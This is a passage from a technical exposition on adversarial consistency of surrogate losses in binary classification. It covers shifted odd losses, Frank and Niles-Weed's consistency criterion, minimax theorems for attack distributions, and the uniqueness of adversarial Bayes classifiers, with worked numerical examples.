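Giving up convexity is not enough to make a loss consistent under attack. Meunier and colleagues rule out every loss of the form φ(α) = λ + ψ(α), where λ is a constant and ψ is an odd function, meaning that ψ(−α) = −ψ(α). The ψ terms cancel in the symmetrised loss (φ(α) + φ(−α))/2, so it equals λ at every score and 0 is one of its minimisers. The sigmoid has this form with λ = 1/2. So does the symmetric ramp, which falls linearly from 1 at α = −1 to 0 at α = 1 and is constant outside that interval.

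The table shows the symmetrised loss at three scores, with ρ = 1 and τ = 1 as before.

| Loss | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 | Is 0 a minimiser? | Adversarially calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | no |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.813 | 1.549 | yes | no |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.543 | 10.068 | yes | no |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Symmetric ramp | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | no |
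| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| Shifted sigmoid | 0.731 | 0.690 | 0.551 | no | yes |

The same functions f_n show that the sigmoid loss is not consistent on the ball. Their adversarial sigmoid risk is 0.525 at n = 10 and 0.502 at n = 100, close to the minimum of 0.5. Unlike the logistic loss, the sigmoid does not penalise large scores on tied inputs, so minimising its risk does not rule out f_n. The constant score 10 is also optimal for the sigmoid and has an adversarial error of 1/2, but consistency requires every sequence that minimises the surrogate risk to minimise the adversarial error too.

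### Shifted odd losses

Moving such a loss to the right repairs it. Meunier and colleagues define a shifted odd loss as

$$\phi(\alpha)=\lambda+\psi(\alpha-\tau),\qquad \tau>0,$$

where ψ is a continuous, non-increasing odd function that never falls below −λ and is strictly decreasing near 0. At score 0 the symmetrised loss is now λ + ψ(−τ), which is greater than λ. As the score goes to +∞ or −∞, the symmetrised loss falls back to λ. The best scores for a tied input are therefore far from 0, in either direction, and the classifier has to commit to one label.

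For the shifted sigmoid, the main example, the adversarial surrogate risk of f_n on the ball tends to 0.731. The lowest possible value is 0.5, so f_n is no longer a minimising sequence. Any positive shift τ is enough for calibration, whatever the radius ε, but a small τ leaves only a small gap between the limit and the lowest possible value. With τ = 0.1, the risk of f_n tends to 0.525.

The ρ-margin loss belongs to the same family, because it is a symmetric ramp of width ρ shifted right by ρ/2. It is constant to the left of 0, so it does not satisfy the strict-decrease assumption in the converse theorem. The argument for tied inputs still works, because the best scores are then either at least ρ, where the loss is 0, or at most −ρ, where the loss is 1.

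Calibration concerns one input at a time, and under attack it does not immediately imply consistency, because the ε-balls of different inputs overlap. A score that is best for one input may be bad for its neighbour, so we can no longer minimise the risk separately at each point. Meunier and colleagues conjectured that shifted odd losses are adversarially consistent but could not prove it.

A weaker result holds for odd losses, shifted or not, that tend to 1 at −∞ and to 0 at +∞. An optimal attack distribution results when the adversary moves each input by at most ε to make the best achievable error as large as possible. Along any minimising sequence of the adversarial surrogate risk, the error on this fixed distribution approaches the lowest adversarial error.

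However, a fixed attack does not react to the classifier. On the ball, leaving every input in place is an optimal attack, since no classifier can then have an error below 1/2. The functions f_n have an error of 1/2 against this attack and 1 against an adversary who sees the scores first. The result also covers the unshifted sigmoid, which is not consistent, so a proof of the conjecture had to use the shift. Frank and Niles-Weed found such a proof a year later.

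### How much the counterexample proves

Frank objects that the counterexample concerns only "a single, atypical distribution". The two classes have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than a constant guess, and nobody would train one on such data. The score function also changes sign at an isolated point.

The example proves that for every convex loss and every ε above 0, there is a distribution on which some minimising sequence of the adversarial surrogate risk does not minimise the adversarial error. This rules out a guarantee of consistency for every distribution, but it does not imply that a convex loss fails on a particular data set, or that gradient descent would ever produce a function like f_n. In the conference version of their paper, Meunier and colleagues suggest that inconsistent losses can leave adversarial training far from the optimum, but they report no experiments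 to support this.

The failure is less unusual than the ball example suggests, partly because the tied inputs can be a small part of the data. If 10 per cent of the data lie on the ball and the rest form distant clusters without label noise, a sequence of functions can behave like f_n on the ball and give the clusters ever larger scores of the correct sign. Its surrogate risk approaches the lowest possible value, but its adversarial error is 0.1 instead of the optimal 0.05.

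Convex losses can also fail when the labels are noiseless and the score function is simple. In the earlier example with three inputs on the line, −2 has the label −1, while 0.5 and 3 have the label +1. At ε = 1.5, the lowest adversarial error is 1/3 and the lowest adversarial hinge risk is 2/3. Let f_n be the continuous, increasing function that equals (x + 0.75)/n up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 1.5, and stays at 1 after that. Its only boundary is halfway between −2 and 0.5.

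The adversary can move the input −2 to −0.5, where the score is 0.25/n, and the input 0.5 to −1, where the score is −0.25/n. Each move causes a mistake with a hinge loss of 1 + 0.25/n, while the third input keeps a score of 1 and a loss of 0. At n = 100, the adversarial hinge risk is 0.668, almost the lowest possible, but the adversarial error is 2/3, twice the lowest possible.

Frank extends the construction to two normal distributions with equal variance whose means are at most 2ε apart. Suppose the classes are equally likely, the standard deviation is 1, the means are 0 for label −1 and 1 for label +1, and ε = 0.5. The adversary can shift both classes to the mean 0.5, where they coincide, so the lowest adversarial error is 1/2. A score of 1/n at x = 1 and −1/n elsewhere gives an error of about 0.62 for every n, yet its surrogate risk tends to φ(0), the lowest possible surrogate risk, as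 n grows. If the score is 1/n at every whole number and −1/n elsewhere, the adversary can reach a score of either sign from any point, so the error is 1.

In all these examples, the adversary can turn part of the data into ties. Convex losses may still be consistent on the many distributions where it cannot.

A different defence of convex losses comes from Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*. They agree that a small surrogate risk does not guarantee a small error, and they give an example with just two inputs, each equally likely to have either label and each within reach of the other. But they attribute the failure to the rule that the label changes at a score of 0. If we may choose another threshold t after training, and predict +1 only for scores of at least t, a guarantee returns. For the logistic loss on a bounded input space, their theorem gives

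$$\inf_t R^{\varepsilon}(f-t)-\inf_h R^{\varepsilon}(h)\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt6}{2}\,\sqrt{R^{\varepsilon}_\phi(f)-\inf_h R^{\varepsilon}_\phi(h)}$$

for every score function f and every distribution, where h ranges over all measurable functions.

On the ball, f₁₀₀ has an excess logistic risk of 0.005, so some threshold must reduce its adversarial error to 0.587 or less. Any threshold above 0.01 reduces it to 1/2, because the classifier then predicts −1 everywhere. In the example with three inputs, a threshold of 0.5 reduces the error of f₁₀₀ from 2/3 to the optimal 1/3.

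Li and Telgarsky conclude that convex losses remain an appropriate choice under attack, while Meunier and colleagues call for new losses. Both positions are compatible with the theorems. Choosing a threshold after training is much easier than optimising a non-convex loss, but the theorem guarantees only that a good threshold exists. Finding it requires estimating the adversarial 0/1 risk at different thresholds on held-out data, and the accuracy of those estimates depends on the strength of the attack used.

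## Which losses are consistent for every distribution

Meunier and colleagues could test a loss at one input at a time, but they could not prove that a loss which passes their test also works on a whole distribution. Frank and Niles-Weed closed this gap in 2023. They proved that a surrogate loss φ is adversarially consistent exactly when

$$C_\phi^*(1/2)=\inf_\alpha\Big[\tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)\Big]<\phi(0).$$

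The condition requires that, when both labels are equally likely at an input, some score has a strictly lower expected loss than the score 0. If no score does, the functions f_n on the ball are a minimising sequence with an adversarial error of 1, so the condition is necessary. The new part of the theorem is that the condition is also sufficient. Before this result, Frank and Niles-Weed knew of no loss that anybody had shown to be adversarially consistent.

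The condition depends only on the loss, not on the radius ε, the norm or the dimension of the inputs.

### Applying the criterion

The table shows the criterion applied to five of the losses from the earlier sections and to two capped versions of the hinge loss. The shifted sigmoid has τ = 1, and the values for the ρ-margin loss are the same for every ρ.

| Loss | C_φ\*(1/2) | φ(0) | Difference | Adversarially consistent |
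|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | no |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| ρ-margin | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| Shifted sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.231 | yes |
| Hinge, capped at 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Hinge, capped at 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | yes |

Capping a convex loss φ makes it consistent only if the cap is below 2φ(0). Let the capped loss be min(B, φ), with B above φ(0). As the score grows, this loss tends to 0 for one label and to B for the other, so the expected loss at a tied input tends to B/2. If B is below 2φ(0), this limit is below φ(0) and the capped loss is consistent. If B is at least 2φ(0), no score gives a lower expected loss at a tied input than a score of 0. Convexity keeps the average of the two labels' losses at or above φ(0) until the cap applies, and after that the average is at least B/2.

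The cap must therefore be below 1.386 for the logistic loss, which reaches that value at a margin of −1.10, and below 2 for the hinge loss, which reaches that value at a margin of −1. A cap that affects only extreme outliers is too high to make either loss consistent.

An unbounded loss can also be consistent for every distribution, because it is enough for some score to have a lower expected loss than the score 0 at a tied input. For example, the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 becomes unbounded if it is changed to grow linearly once the margin falls below −5. At a tied input, the score 1 still has an expected loss of 1/2, compared with 1 at the score 0.

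### The ball again

The next table uses the ball with two identical classes again. It compares f₁₀₀, whose sign at the centre differs from its sign elsewhere, with some constant scores under the logistic loss and the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1.

| Score function | Adversarial error | Adversarial logistic risk | Adversarial ρ-margin risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁₀₀ | 1 | 0.698 | 1 |
| Constant 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 |
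| Constant 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.75 |
| Constant 1 | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.5 |
| Constant −1 | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.5 |

f₁₀₀ is almost optimal under the logistic loss, but its risk under the ρ-margin loss is 1, twice the lowest possible value. The ρ-margin risk is also 1 for every other f_n, and for any function that takes both signs within the adversary's reach of every input, because the adversary can always find a margin of 0 or less, where the loss is 1.

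The constant 0 also has a ρ-margin risk of 1, although its adversarial error is optimal. So minimising this risk moves the function away from 0 in either direction, and a sequence that approaches the lowest risk cannot end up among functions like f_n.

### Attacks as distributions

This argument worked because the adversary could move any input in the ball to any other. To cover neighbourhoods that overlap only partly, Frank and Niles-Weed describe the adversary's moves as a change in the data distribution.

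Let P be the distribution of the inputs in one class. The adversary moves each input by at most ε, which produces another distribution Q. The Wasserstein-∞ distance measures how far the adversary has to go:

$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\ \|x-x'\|.$$

Here γ is a coupling of P and Q, a plan for how much probability to move from each x to each x′. The essential supremum is the length of the longest move in the plan, ignoring moves of probability 0, and the infimum is the smallest such length over all plans. The Wasserstein-∞ ball of radius ε around P is the set of distributions within distance ε of P, which are exactly the ones the adversary can produce.

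More familiar Wasserstein distances use an average of the moves. A plan that moves 1 per cent of the data by 10 units and leaves the rest in place has an average move of 0.1, but its longest move is 10. The threat model limits every move, so the distance must use the longest one.

A coupling can also split the probability at one input and send the parts to different places. Suppose an input at 0 has label −1 and probability 1/2, inputs at −2 and 2 have label +1 and probability 1/4 each, and ε = 1. Any classifier has an adversarial error of at least 1/2, because to protect the input at 0 it must predict −1 on the interval from −1 to 1, and the adversary can then move both positive inputs into that interval.

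If the adversary must move all the probability at 0 to a single point, it can reach only one of the positive inputs, and the best classifier for the moved distribution has an error of 1/4. If it can instead send half of that probability to −1 and half to 1, the two labels are equally likely at both points, and every classifier has an error of 1/2.

With this description, the adversarial surrogate risk is a supremum over distributions:

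$$R_\phi^{\varepsilon}(f)=\sup_{Q}\,R_\phi(f;Q),$$

where R_φ(f; Q) is the ordinary surrogate risk of f on data from Q, and Q ranges over the distributions in which each class has moved by at most ε in the Wasserstein-∞ distance. The same holds for the 0/1 loss under suitable conditions. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, compare this definition with several others in the literature and find that some of them are not always well defined. For certain classifiers, the set of inputs from which the adversary can cause a mistake is too irregular to have a probability in the usual sense. The theory avoids the problem by working with a slightly larger family of measurable sets.

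### The minimax theorems

The lowest adversarial risk is now the value of a game. The learner picks f, the adversary sees f and picks Q, and the learner pays R_φ(f; Q). If the adversary had to pick Q first, the learner could respond with the best score function for that Q, so the value could only be lower. The minimax theorem states that the order makes no difference:

$$\inf_f\,\sup_Q\,R_\phi(f;Q)=\sup_Q\,\inf_f\,R_\phi(f;Q).$$

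On the right-hand side, the learner chooses after the data distribution Q is fixed, as in ordinary training without an adversary. The inner infimum is therefore the average of C_φ\*(η_Q(x)), where η_Q(x) is the probability of the label +1 at x under Q. A distribution Q\* that attains the supremum is an optimal attack distribution.

In the example with three inputs on the line, −2 has the label −1, while 0.5 and 3 have the label +1. With ε = 1.5, an optimal attack moves −2 and 0.5 to −0.75 and leaves 3 in place. Two thirds of the data then lie at a point where both labels are equally likely, and the label of the remaining third is certain. The lowest hinge risk on this distribution is (2/3)·1 + (1/3)·0 = 2/3, and the lowest error is (2/3)·(1/2) = 1/3. Both equal the lowest adversarial values computed directly in the earlier sections. Moving −2 and 0.5 to any other shared point between −1 and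 −0.5 is also optimal.

Pydi and Jog proved the first theorem of this kind, for the 0/1 loss and classes with a probability density. With densities, the adversary only needs a map that sends each input to one new point, without splitting its probability among several. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, extended the theorem to surrogate losses and to all distributions.

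Their main obstacle was that the adversarial surrogate risk is not a convex function of f when φ is not convex, while the standard duality theorems need convexity. They therefore replaced φ(f) and φ(−f) with two separate functions h₁ and h₀, which have to satisfy

$$\eta\,h_1(x)+(1-\eta)\,h_0(x)\ \ge\ C_\phi^*(\eta)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and } \eta.$$

Every score function yields such a pair, but many pairs do not come from any score function, so the new problem is a relaxation of the original problem. The relaxation is convex, and the Fenchel-Rockafellar duality theorem gives its minimax equality. Frank and Niles-Weed then show that the relaxation has the same minimum as the original problem.

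Their proof also constructs a function η̂ that depends on the data and on ε but not on the loss. For every φ, the score function that assigns each x the smallest of the optimal scores for η̂(x) minimises the adversarial surrogate risk. The same η̂ can therefore be used to construct an optimal robust model for the logistic loss and another for the hinge loss.

The ρ-margin loss gives a short proof of the minimax theorem for the 0/1 loss without the density assumption. Both losses have the same minimum conditional risk, min(η, 1 − η), so they have the same value when the adversary moves first. When the learner moves first, the 0/1 value is at most the ρ-margin value, because the ρ-margin loss is an upper bound on the 0/1 loss. It is also at least the 0/1 value with the adversary first. These two bounds are equal, so the 0/1 value is the same whichever player moves first.

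Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that these theorems may explain transfer attacks, in which perturbations computed against one neural network also fool another. An optimal attack distribution is a best attack against every minimiser of the adversarial surrogate risk, so it depends on the data and not on a particular model. This explanation is plausible for networks that are close to optimal, but nobody knows how close a trained network is. Frank and Niles-Weed describe computing optimal attacks as an open problem.

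### Two conditions on a minimising sequence

Fix an optimal attack distribution Q\* for the surrogate loss. Because the lowest surrogate risk on Q\* equals the lowest adversarial surrogate risk, we can split the excess risk of any score function f into two parts:

$$R_\phi^{\varepsilon}(f)-\inf_g R_\phi^{\varepsilon}(g)=\underbrace{R_\phi^{\varepsilon}(f)-R_\phi(f;Q^*)}_{\text{attack gap}}+\underbrace{R_\phi(f;Q^*)-\inf_g R_\phi(g;Q^*)}_{\text{excess on the attacked data}}.$$

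The attack gap is the adversary's gain from reacting to f instead of using the fixed attack Q\*. Neither part can be negative, so along a minimising sequence f_n both must tend to 0. These are the two approximate complementary slackness conditions:

1. On data from Q\*, without any further adversary, f_n approaches the lowest surrogate risk.
2. In the limit, Q\* is as damaging to f_n as the best possible attack.

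In optimisation, complementary slackness conditions relate the solution of a problem to the solution of its dual. Here, the two problems are the learner's and the adversary's. Under the exact conditions, f is a minimiser and Q\* is an optimal attack if and only if both parts are 0. Frank and Niles-Weed need the approximate version because consistency concerns sequences.

The 0/1 loss has the same two conditions, with the error in place of the surrogate risk. If f_n satisfies both on Q\*, its adversarial error tends to the lowest error on Q\*. This limit cannot exceed the lowest adversarial error, since the adversary gains nothing by moving first. So f_n is a minimising sequence of the adversarial 0/1 risk. This argument doesn't assume that an attack optimal for the surrogate is also optimal for the 0/1 loss.

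The theorem now reduces to showing that the two conditions for the surrogate imply the two for the 0/1 loss. The first implication is just consistency on clean data, applied to Q\*. The second is harder because the 0/1 loss jumps at a score of 0, so a small attack gap in the surrogate could still correspond to a large gap in the error if the scores on the attacked data were close to 0.

### Good scores stay away from 0

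Frank and Niles-Weed rule this out with a lemma: if C_φ\*(1/2) < φ(0), there is a number a > 0 such that for every η, all scores that minimise the conditional risk are at least a in absolute value. The proof writes the conditional risk as

$$C_\phi(\eta,\alpha)=\tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big)+\big(\eta-\tfrac12\big)\big(\phi(\alpha)-\phi(-\alpha)\big).$$

Let a be the smallest non-negative score that minimises the first term. It is above 0, because by assumption 0 is not a minimiser. On the interval from −a to a, the first term is lowest only at the two ends. When η is above one half, the second term never increases with α and is lower at a than at −a, so a has a lower conditional risk than any other score in the interval. When η is below one half, the same holds for −a.

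These best scores also have the correct sign, which follows from the same sign change as in the proof for clean data. So such a loss is consistent on clean data too.

Minimising sequences require a slightly stronger statement. Frank and Niles-Weed choose a threshold c between 0 and a, with φ(c) halfway between φ(0) and φ(a), and show that every score between −c and c has a conditional risk at least δ above the minimum, where δ > 0 does not depend on η. By Markov's inequality, the share of the attacked data with a score between −c and c is at most the excess surrogate risk on Q\* divided by δ. The table lists the constants for three losses and the resulting share when the excess risk is 0.001.

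| Loss | a | c | δ | Largest share of scores between −c and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin, ρ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4% |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | ∞ | 1.55 | 0.147 | 0.7% |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 0.1 | ∞ | 1.13 | 0.018 | 5.4% |

The best scores of the shifted sigmoid are infinite for every shift. But a small shift makes δ small, because the loss is then almost the ordinary sigmoid, for which δ would be 0.

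### From small gaps to few mistakes

Consider an input x with the label +1 that the attack Q\* moves to x′. Suppose that the adversary can cause a mistake at x, so some point within reach has a score of 0 or less. The largest surrogate loss within reach is then at least φ(0). There are three possibilities for the score at x′:

- It is above c. The loss at x′ is then below φ(c), so this input contributes more than φ(0) − φ(c) to the attack gap. The attack gap tends to 0, so the share of such inputs does too.
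- It lies between −c and c. By the lemma, the share of such inputs tends to 0.
- It is below −c. The fixed attack then causes a mistake as well.

Q\* already causes every mistake that an adaptive adversary can cause, except on a share of the data that tends to zero. The same argument covers the label −1. The attack gap therefore tends to zero for the 0/1 loss too, and f_n minimises the adversarial error.

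If C_φ\*(1/2) equals φ(0), the second case is no longer rare. The score 0 is then optimal wherever the attack creates a tie, so f_n can approach 0 there and take both signs nearby with almost no increase in surrogate risk. This happens in the example with three inputs on the line. The earlier section used a continuous, increasing function f₁₀₀ whose score is (x + 0.75)/100 up to x = 1 and reaches 1 at x = 1.5. Its score at the meeting point −0.75 is 0. With ρ = 1, splitting its excess risk into the two parts gives the following values.

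| Loss | Attack gap | Excess on the attacked data | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.0017 | 0 | 0.0017 |
| 0/1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| ρ-margin | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The fixed attack causes one mistake, on the input 0.5, because a score of 0 counts as a prediction of −1. An adversary who reacts to f₁₀₀ moves the input −2 slightly further than the fixed attack does, to a point with a score of 0.0025, and causes a second mistake. This raises the error by 1/3 but the hinge risk by less than 0.002. The extra move doesn't change the ρ-margin loss, which is already 1 at a score of 0. The ρ-margin loss still rules out f₁₀₀, because a score of 0 at a tie is far from optimal under this loss.

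### Calibration is enough after all

The lemma shows that the inequality C_φ\*(1/2) < φ(0) implies calibration on clean data, so one of Meunier and colleagues' two requirements for adversarial calibration is redundant. Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem also covers the ρ-margin loss without the extra assumption that the loss is strictly decreasing near 0.

For unrestricted score functions and the losses considered here, adversarial calibration and adversarial consistency are equivalent, because consistency implies calibration, calibration implies the inequality, and the inequality implies consistency. In particular, the shifted odd losses are consistent, as Meunier and colleagues conjectured.

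A pointwise condition suffices because, by the minimax theorem, the inputs become separate problems again under a different distribution, Q\*. Under Q\*, each point has its own probability of the label +1 and its own best score, and the overlapping neighbourhoods matter only through the attack gap.

Meunier and colleagues count a score of 0 as a prediction of +1, while Frank and Niles-Weed count it as −1. Exchanging the labels turns one convention into the other and leaves C_φ\*(1/2) unchanged, so the criterion is the same under both.

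### Assumptions and the case of several classes

The theorem assumes two classes, inputs in ℝ^d, an adversary who can move each input anywhere within a norm ball, and a learner who may choose any measurable score function. The loss only has to meet the general definition of a surrogate. Frank and Niles-Weed note that their proof also works for other sets of perturbations if the existence and minimax theorems hold for those sets.

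A loss can fail the guarantee even on distributions without isolated points. The logistic loss, for example, fails on a uniform distribution on a ball, which has a density. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022), an earlier preprint, wrongly claimed that for data with a density, every loss that is consistent on clean data is also adversarially consistent. It set out to compare the exact minimisers of the two risks, which do not determine consistency under attack. The 2023 theorem replaces that claim.

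At least part of the negative result carries over to more than two classes, where the cross-entropy is still not consistent for every distribution. Suppose only two labels occur in the data, distributed as on the ball. If a model gives all other classes very low scores, the cross-entropy behaves like the logistic loss of the difference between the two remaining scores. When this difference is f_n, the adversarial cross-entropy approaches its lowest value while the adversarial error stays at 1.

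Positive results are less complete for more than two classes than for binary classification. Frank and Niles-Weed mention that Trillos, Jacobs and Kim extended some of the existence and minimax theorems to the multi-class case. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves H-consistency bounds for a family of smooth adversarial comp-sum losses, which are variants of a group of multi-class losses that includes cross-entropy. Such a bound limits the excess adversarial error in terms of the excess surrogate risk within a given class of models. The bounds establish consistency for particular losses, whereas the binary criterion also identifies every loss that is not consistent.

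## When a convex loss is still consistent

In every example so far where a convex loss failed under attack, the adversary could place some of the data at points where both labels were equally likely. Frank (2024) proved that, for data with a density, a convex loss that is consistent on clean data is also adversarially consistent unless every optimal attack leaves some of the data at such points. The theorem states this condition as a property of the best robust classifiers.

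### Adversarial Bayes classifiers

An adversarial Bayes classifier is a classifier with the lowest possible adversarial 0/1 risk for a given distribution. *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri) gives general conditions under which one exists.

Without an adversary, the best label at each point depends only on η at that point, so two optimal classifiers can differ only at ties and on sets of probability 0.

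Under attack, a classifier's prediction at one point matters for every input within ε of it. Suppose a classifier predicts +1 everywhere and we change its prediction at a single point to −1. If the data have a density, the clean error stays the same, but the adversary can now cause a mistake on every positive input within ε of that point. Two classifiers that agree almost everywhere can therefore have different adversarial errors, and finding the best classifier requires comparing whole regions.

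In one dimension, calculus makes this comparison manageable. Let p₁ and p₀ be the densities of the positive and negative inputs, scaled so that together they integrate to 1. If the classifier predicts −1 below a threshold a and +1 above it, the adversary can cause a mistake on positive inputs up to a + ε and on negative inputs from a − ε upwards. Moving the threshold slightly to the right adds mistakes at the rate p₁(a + ε) and removes them at the rate p₀(a − ε). If the densities are continuous at these points, the best threshold must satisfy

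$$p_1(a+\varepsilon)=p_0(a-\varepsilon).$$

At ε = 0, this is the usual condition that the two densities cross. The condition is mirrored for a boundary with +1 on the left. Frank (2024) showed in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, for one-dimensional data with a density, it is enough to consider classifiers whose regions are all intervals longer than 2ε. One can list the points that satisfy the conditions, build the possible classifiers from them, and compare their errors.

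### Uniqueness up to degeneracy

Some differences between optimal classifiers are harmless. In an example from the same paper, the negative inputs are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25 and make up 10 per cent of the data. The positive inputs are spread evenly over the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. At ε = 0.15, the lowest adversarial error is 0.1, and the classifier that predicts +1 everywhere attains it.

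Now cut a hole in this classifier by predicting −1 between −0.1 and 0.1. All positive inputs are more than 0.15 away from the hole, so the adversary cannot use it against them. The hole doesn't protect any negative inputs either, because it is only 0.2 wide and the adversary can push every input out of it. The adversarial error remains 0.1, and it would remain 0.1 if we assigned the labels inside the hole in any other way. (The clean error falls from 0.1 to 0.06, so the choice is not entirely irrelevant.)

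The differences matter on the ball with two identical classes. Predicting +1 everywhere or −1 everywhere gives the lowest possible adversarial error, 1/2, but predicting +1 only at the centre gives an adversarial error of 1.

We represent each classifier by the set of points where it predicts +1. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers A₁ and A₂ are *equivalent up to degeneracy* if every set that contains A₁ ∩ A₂ and lies inside A₁ ∪ A₂ is also optimal. This means that the points where A₁ and A₂ disagree can be given any labels without losing optimality, as long as the other labels stay the same. The adversarial Bayes classifier is *unique up to degeneracy* if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

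For data with a density and ε above 0, Frank proved that uniqueness up to degeneracy is equivalent to each of two other conditions:

- All adversarial Bayes classifiers have the same probability of a mistake on a negative input (and therefore also on a positive one).
- Some optimal attack distribution has no mass at points where both labels are equally likely.

In the example with the hole, every optimal classifier misclassifies all negative inputs and no positive ones, so the first condition holds. On the ball, one constant classifier misclassifies all negative inputs and the other misclassifies none of them.

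Without the density assumption, equivalence between classifiers may not be transitive. Suppose that half of the data sit at −ε with label −1 and the other half at ε with label +1, so that the adversary can move both to 0. Predicting +1 for x > 0, for x ≥ 0 or everywhere gives an error of 1/2. The first classifier is equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but the first is not equivalent to the third, because adding a few points just below 0 to the set x > 0 raises the error to 1.

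### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the data distribution has a density, and φ is a loss that is consistent on clean data and satisfies C_φ\*(1/2) = φ(0). Frank proved that φ is adversarially consistent for this distribution if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

The theorem covers the sigmoid loss and every convex loss that is consistent on clean data. Uniqueness depends only on the data distribution, ε and the norm, so for a given choice of these, the hinge, logistic, exponential and sigmoid losses are either all consistent or all inconsistent.

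For the first direction of the proof, suppose that the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique. Frank shows that some attack distribution Q\* is then optimal for the surrogate and has no mass at ties. The proof for the ρ-margin loss and similar losses needed the scores on the attacked data to stay away from 0, and those losses ensure this even at ties. A convex loss ensures it only away from ties. Where the probability of the label +1 under Q\* differs from one half by at least δ, the score 0 has a conditional risk above the minimum by at least

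$$\phi(0)-C_\phi^*(1/2-\delta)>0,$$

which is 2δ for the hinge loss. Scores sufficiently close to 0 are also worse than the best score by some fixed amount. As the excess surrogate risk tends to 0, such scores must therefore disappear from this part of the data. The remaining part, where the probability is within δ of one half, can be made as small as we like by choosing a small δ, because exact ties have no mass. So only a vanishing share of the attacked data has scores near 0, and the rest of the earlier proof applies.

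For the other direction, Frank uses the function η̂ from the minimax theorem. For any loss, one can construct a minimiser of the adversarial surrogate risk from η̂. The sets where η̂ > 1/2 and where η̂ ≥ 1/2 are both adversarial Bayes classifiers. If uniqueness fails, these two sets are not equivalent, so some set E between them is not an adversarial Bayes classifier.

Because 0 is an optimal score at a tie, the surrogate risk has a minimiser that is positive on the smaller set, negative outside the larger set and 0 in between. Replacing the score 0 with 1/n on E and −1/n outside E gives a sequence of functions whose surrogate risk tends to the minimum as n grows. But every function in the sequence predicts +1 exactly on E, so the error never improves. The functions f_n on the ball are the special case in which E contains only the centre.

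### Two normal distributions

Suppose that both classes are equally likely and normally distributed with the same variance, with means μ₀ < μ₁. The condition for the best threshold has the single solution (μ₀ + μ₁)/2, whatever the radius. If σ is the standard deviation, the adversarial error of this threshold is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon-(\mu_1-\mu_0)/2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This error is below 1/2 exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. In that range the threshold is the only optimal classifier up to degeneracy, so convex losses are consistent. From half the distance onwards, the two constant classifiers are both optimal and convex losses fail.

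The limit is half the distance between the means because the optimal attack, as Frank shows, shifts each class by ε towards the other. Below the limit, the shifted classes are two normal distributions with different means, whose densities are equal at only one point. At or above the limit, the adversary can make the two distributions coincide, as in the earlier example with normal distributions.

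With means 0 and 1 and standard deviation 1, the limit is ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.25, the lowest adversarial error is 0.401 and the lowest adversarial hinge risk is twice that, 0.803. The hinge risk of the functions from the earlier example, whose scores are all 1/n or −1/n, tends to 1, so they no longer minimise the surrogate.

Uniqueness behaves differently if the means are equal and the variances are not. Let both means be 0, and let the positive class have the smaller standard deviation, σ₁ < σ₀. The best classifier then predicts +1 on an interval from −b to b. For equally likely classes, Frank shows that this interval is the only optimal classifier up to degeneracy for every ε, and gives the formula

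$$b(\varepsilon)=\frac{\varepsilon\left(\frac1{\sigma_1^2}+\frac1{\sigma_0^2}\right)+\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_0^2\sigma_1^2}+2\left(\frac1{\sigma_1^2}-\frac1{\sigma_0^2}\right)\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}}}{\frac1{\sigma_1^2}-\frac1{\sigma_0^2}}.$$

Far enough from 0, almost all inputs belong to the wider, negative class, even after the adversary shifts both classes by ε to increase the error. Predicting −1 there always removes more errors on negative inputs than it adds on positive ones, so a constant classifier is never optimal.

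In the table's first case, the means are 0 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1. In the second, the means are equal, with σ₁ = 1 and σ₀ = 2. A constant classifier has an error of 0.5 in both cases.

| ε | Different means: error of the threshold at 0.5 | Convex losses consistent | Equal means: b | Equal means: error of the best interval | Convex losses consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.401 | yes | 1.82 | 0.408 | yes |
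| 0.5 | 0.500 | no | 2.35 | 0.455 | yes |
| 1 | 0.691 | no | 3.57 | 0.494 | yes |
| 2 | 0.933 | no | 6.33 | 0.49999 | yes |

When the means are equal, consistency at a large radius is of very little use. At ε = 2, the best interval improves on a constant prediction by less than 0.00001, so a model can be almost optimal without learning anything about the data.

### Ties at every radius

The adversarial Bayes classifier can be non-unique even when the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique. In another of Frank's examples, x is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and the label +1 has probability 1/4 for x ≤ 0 and 3/4 for x > 0. Neither probability is close to 1/2, and the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique, with its threshold at 0. But the adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique for any ε > 0.

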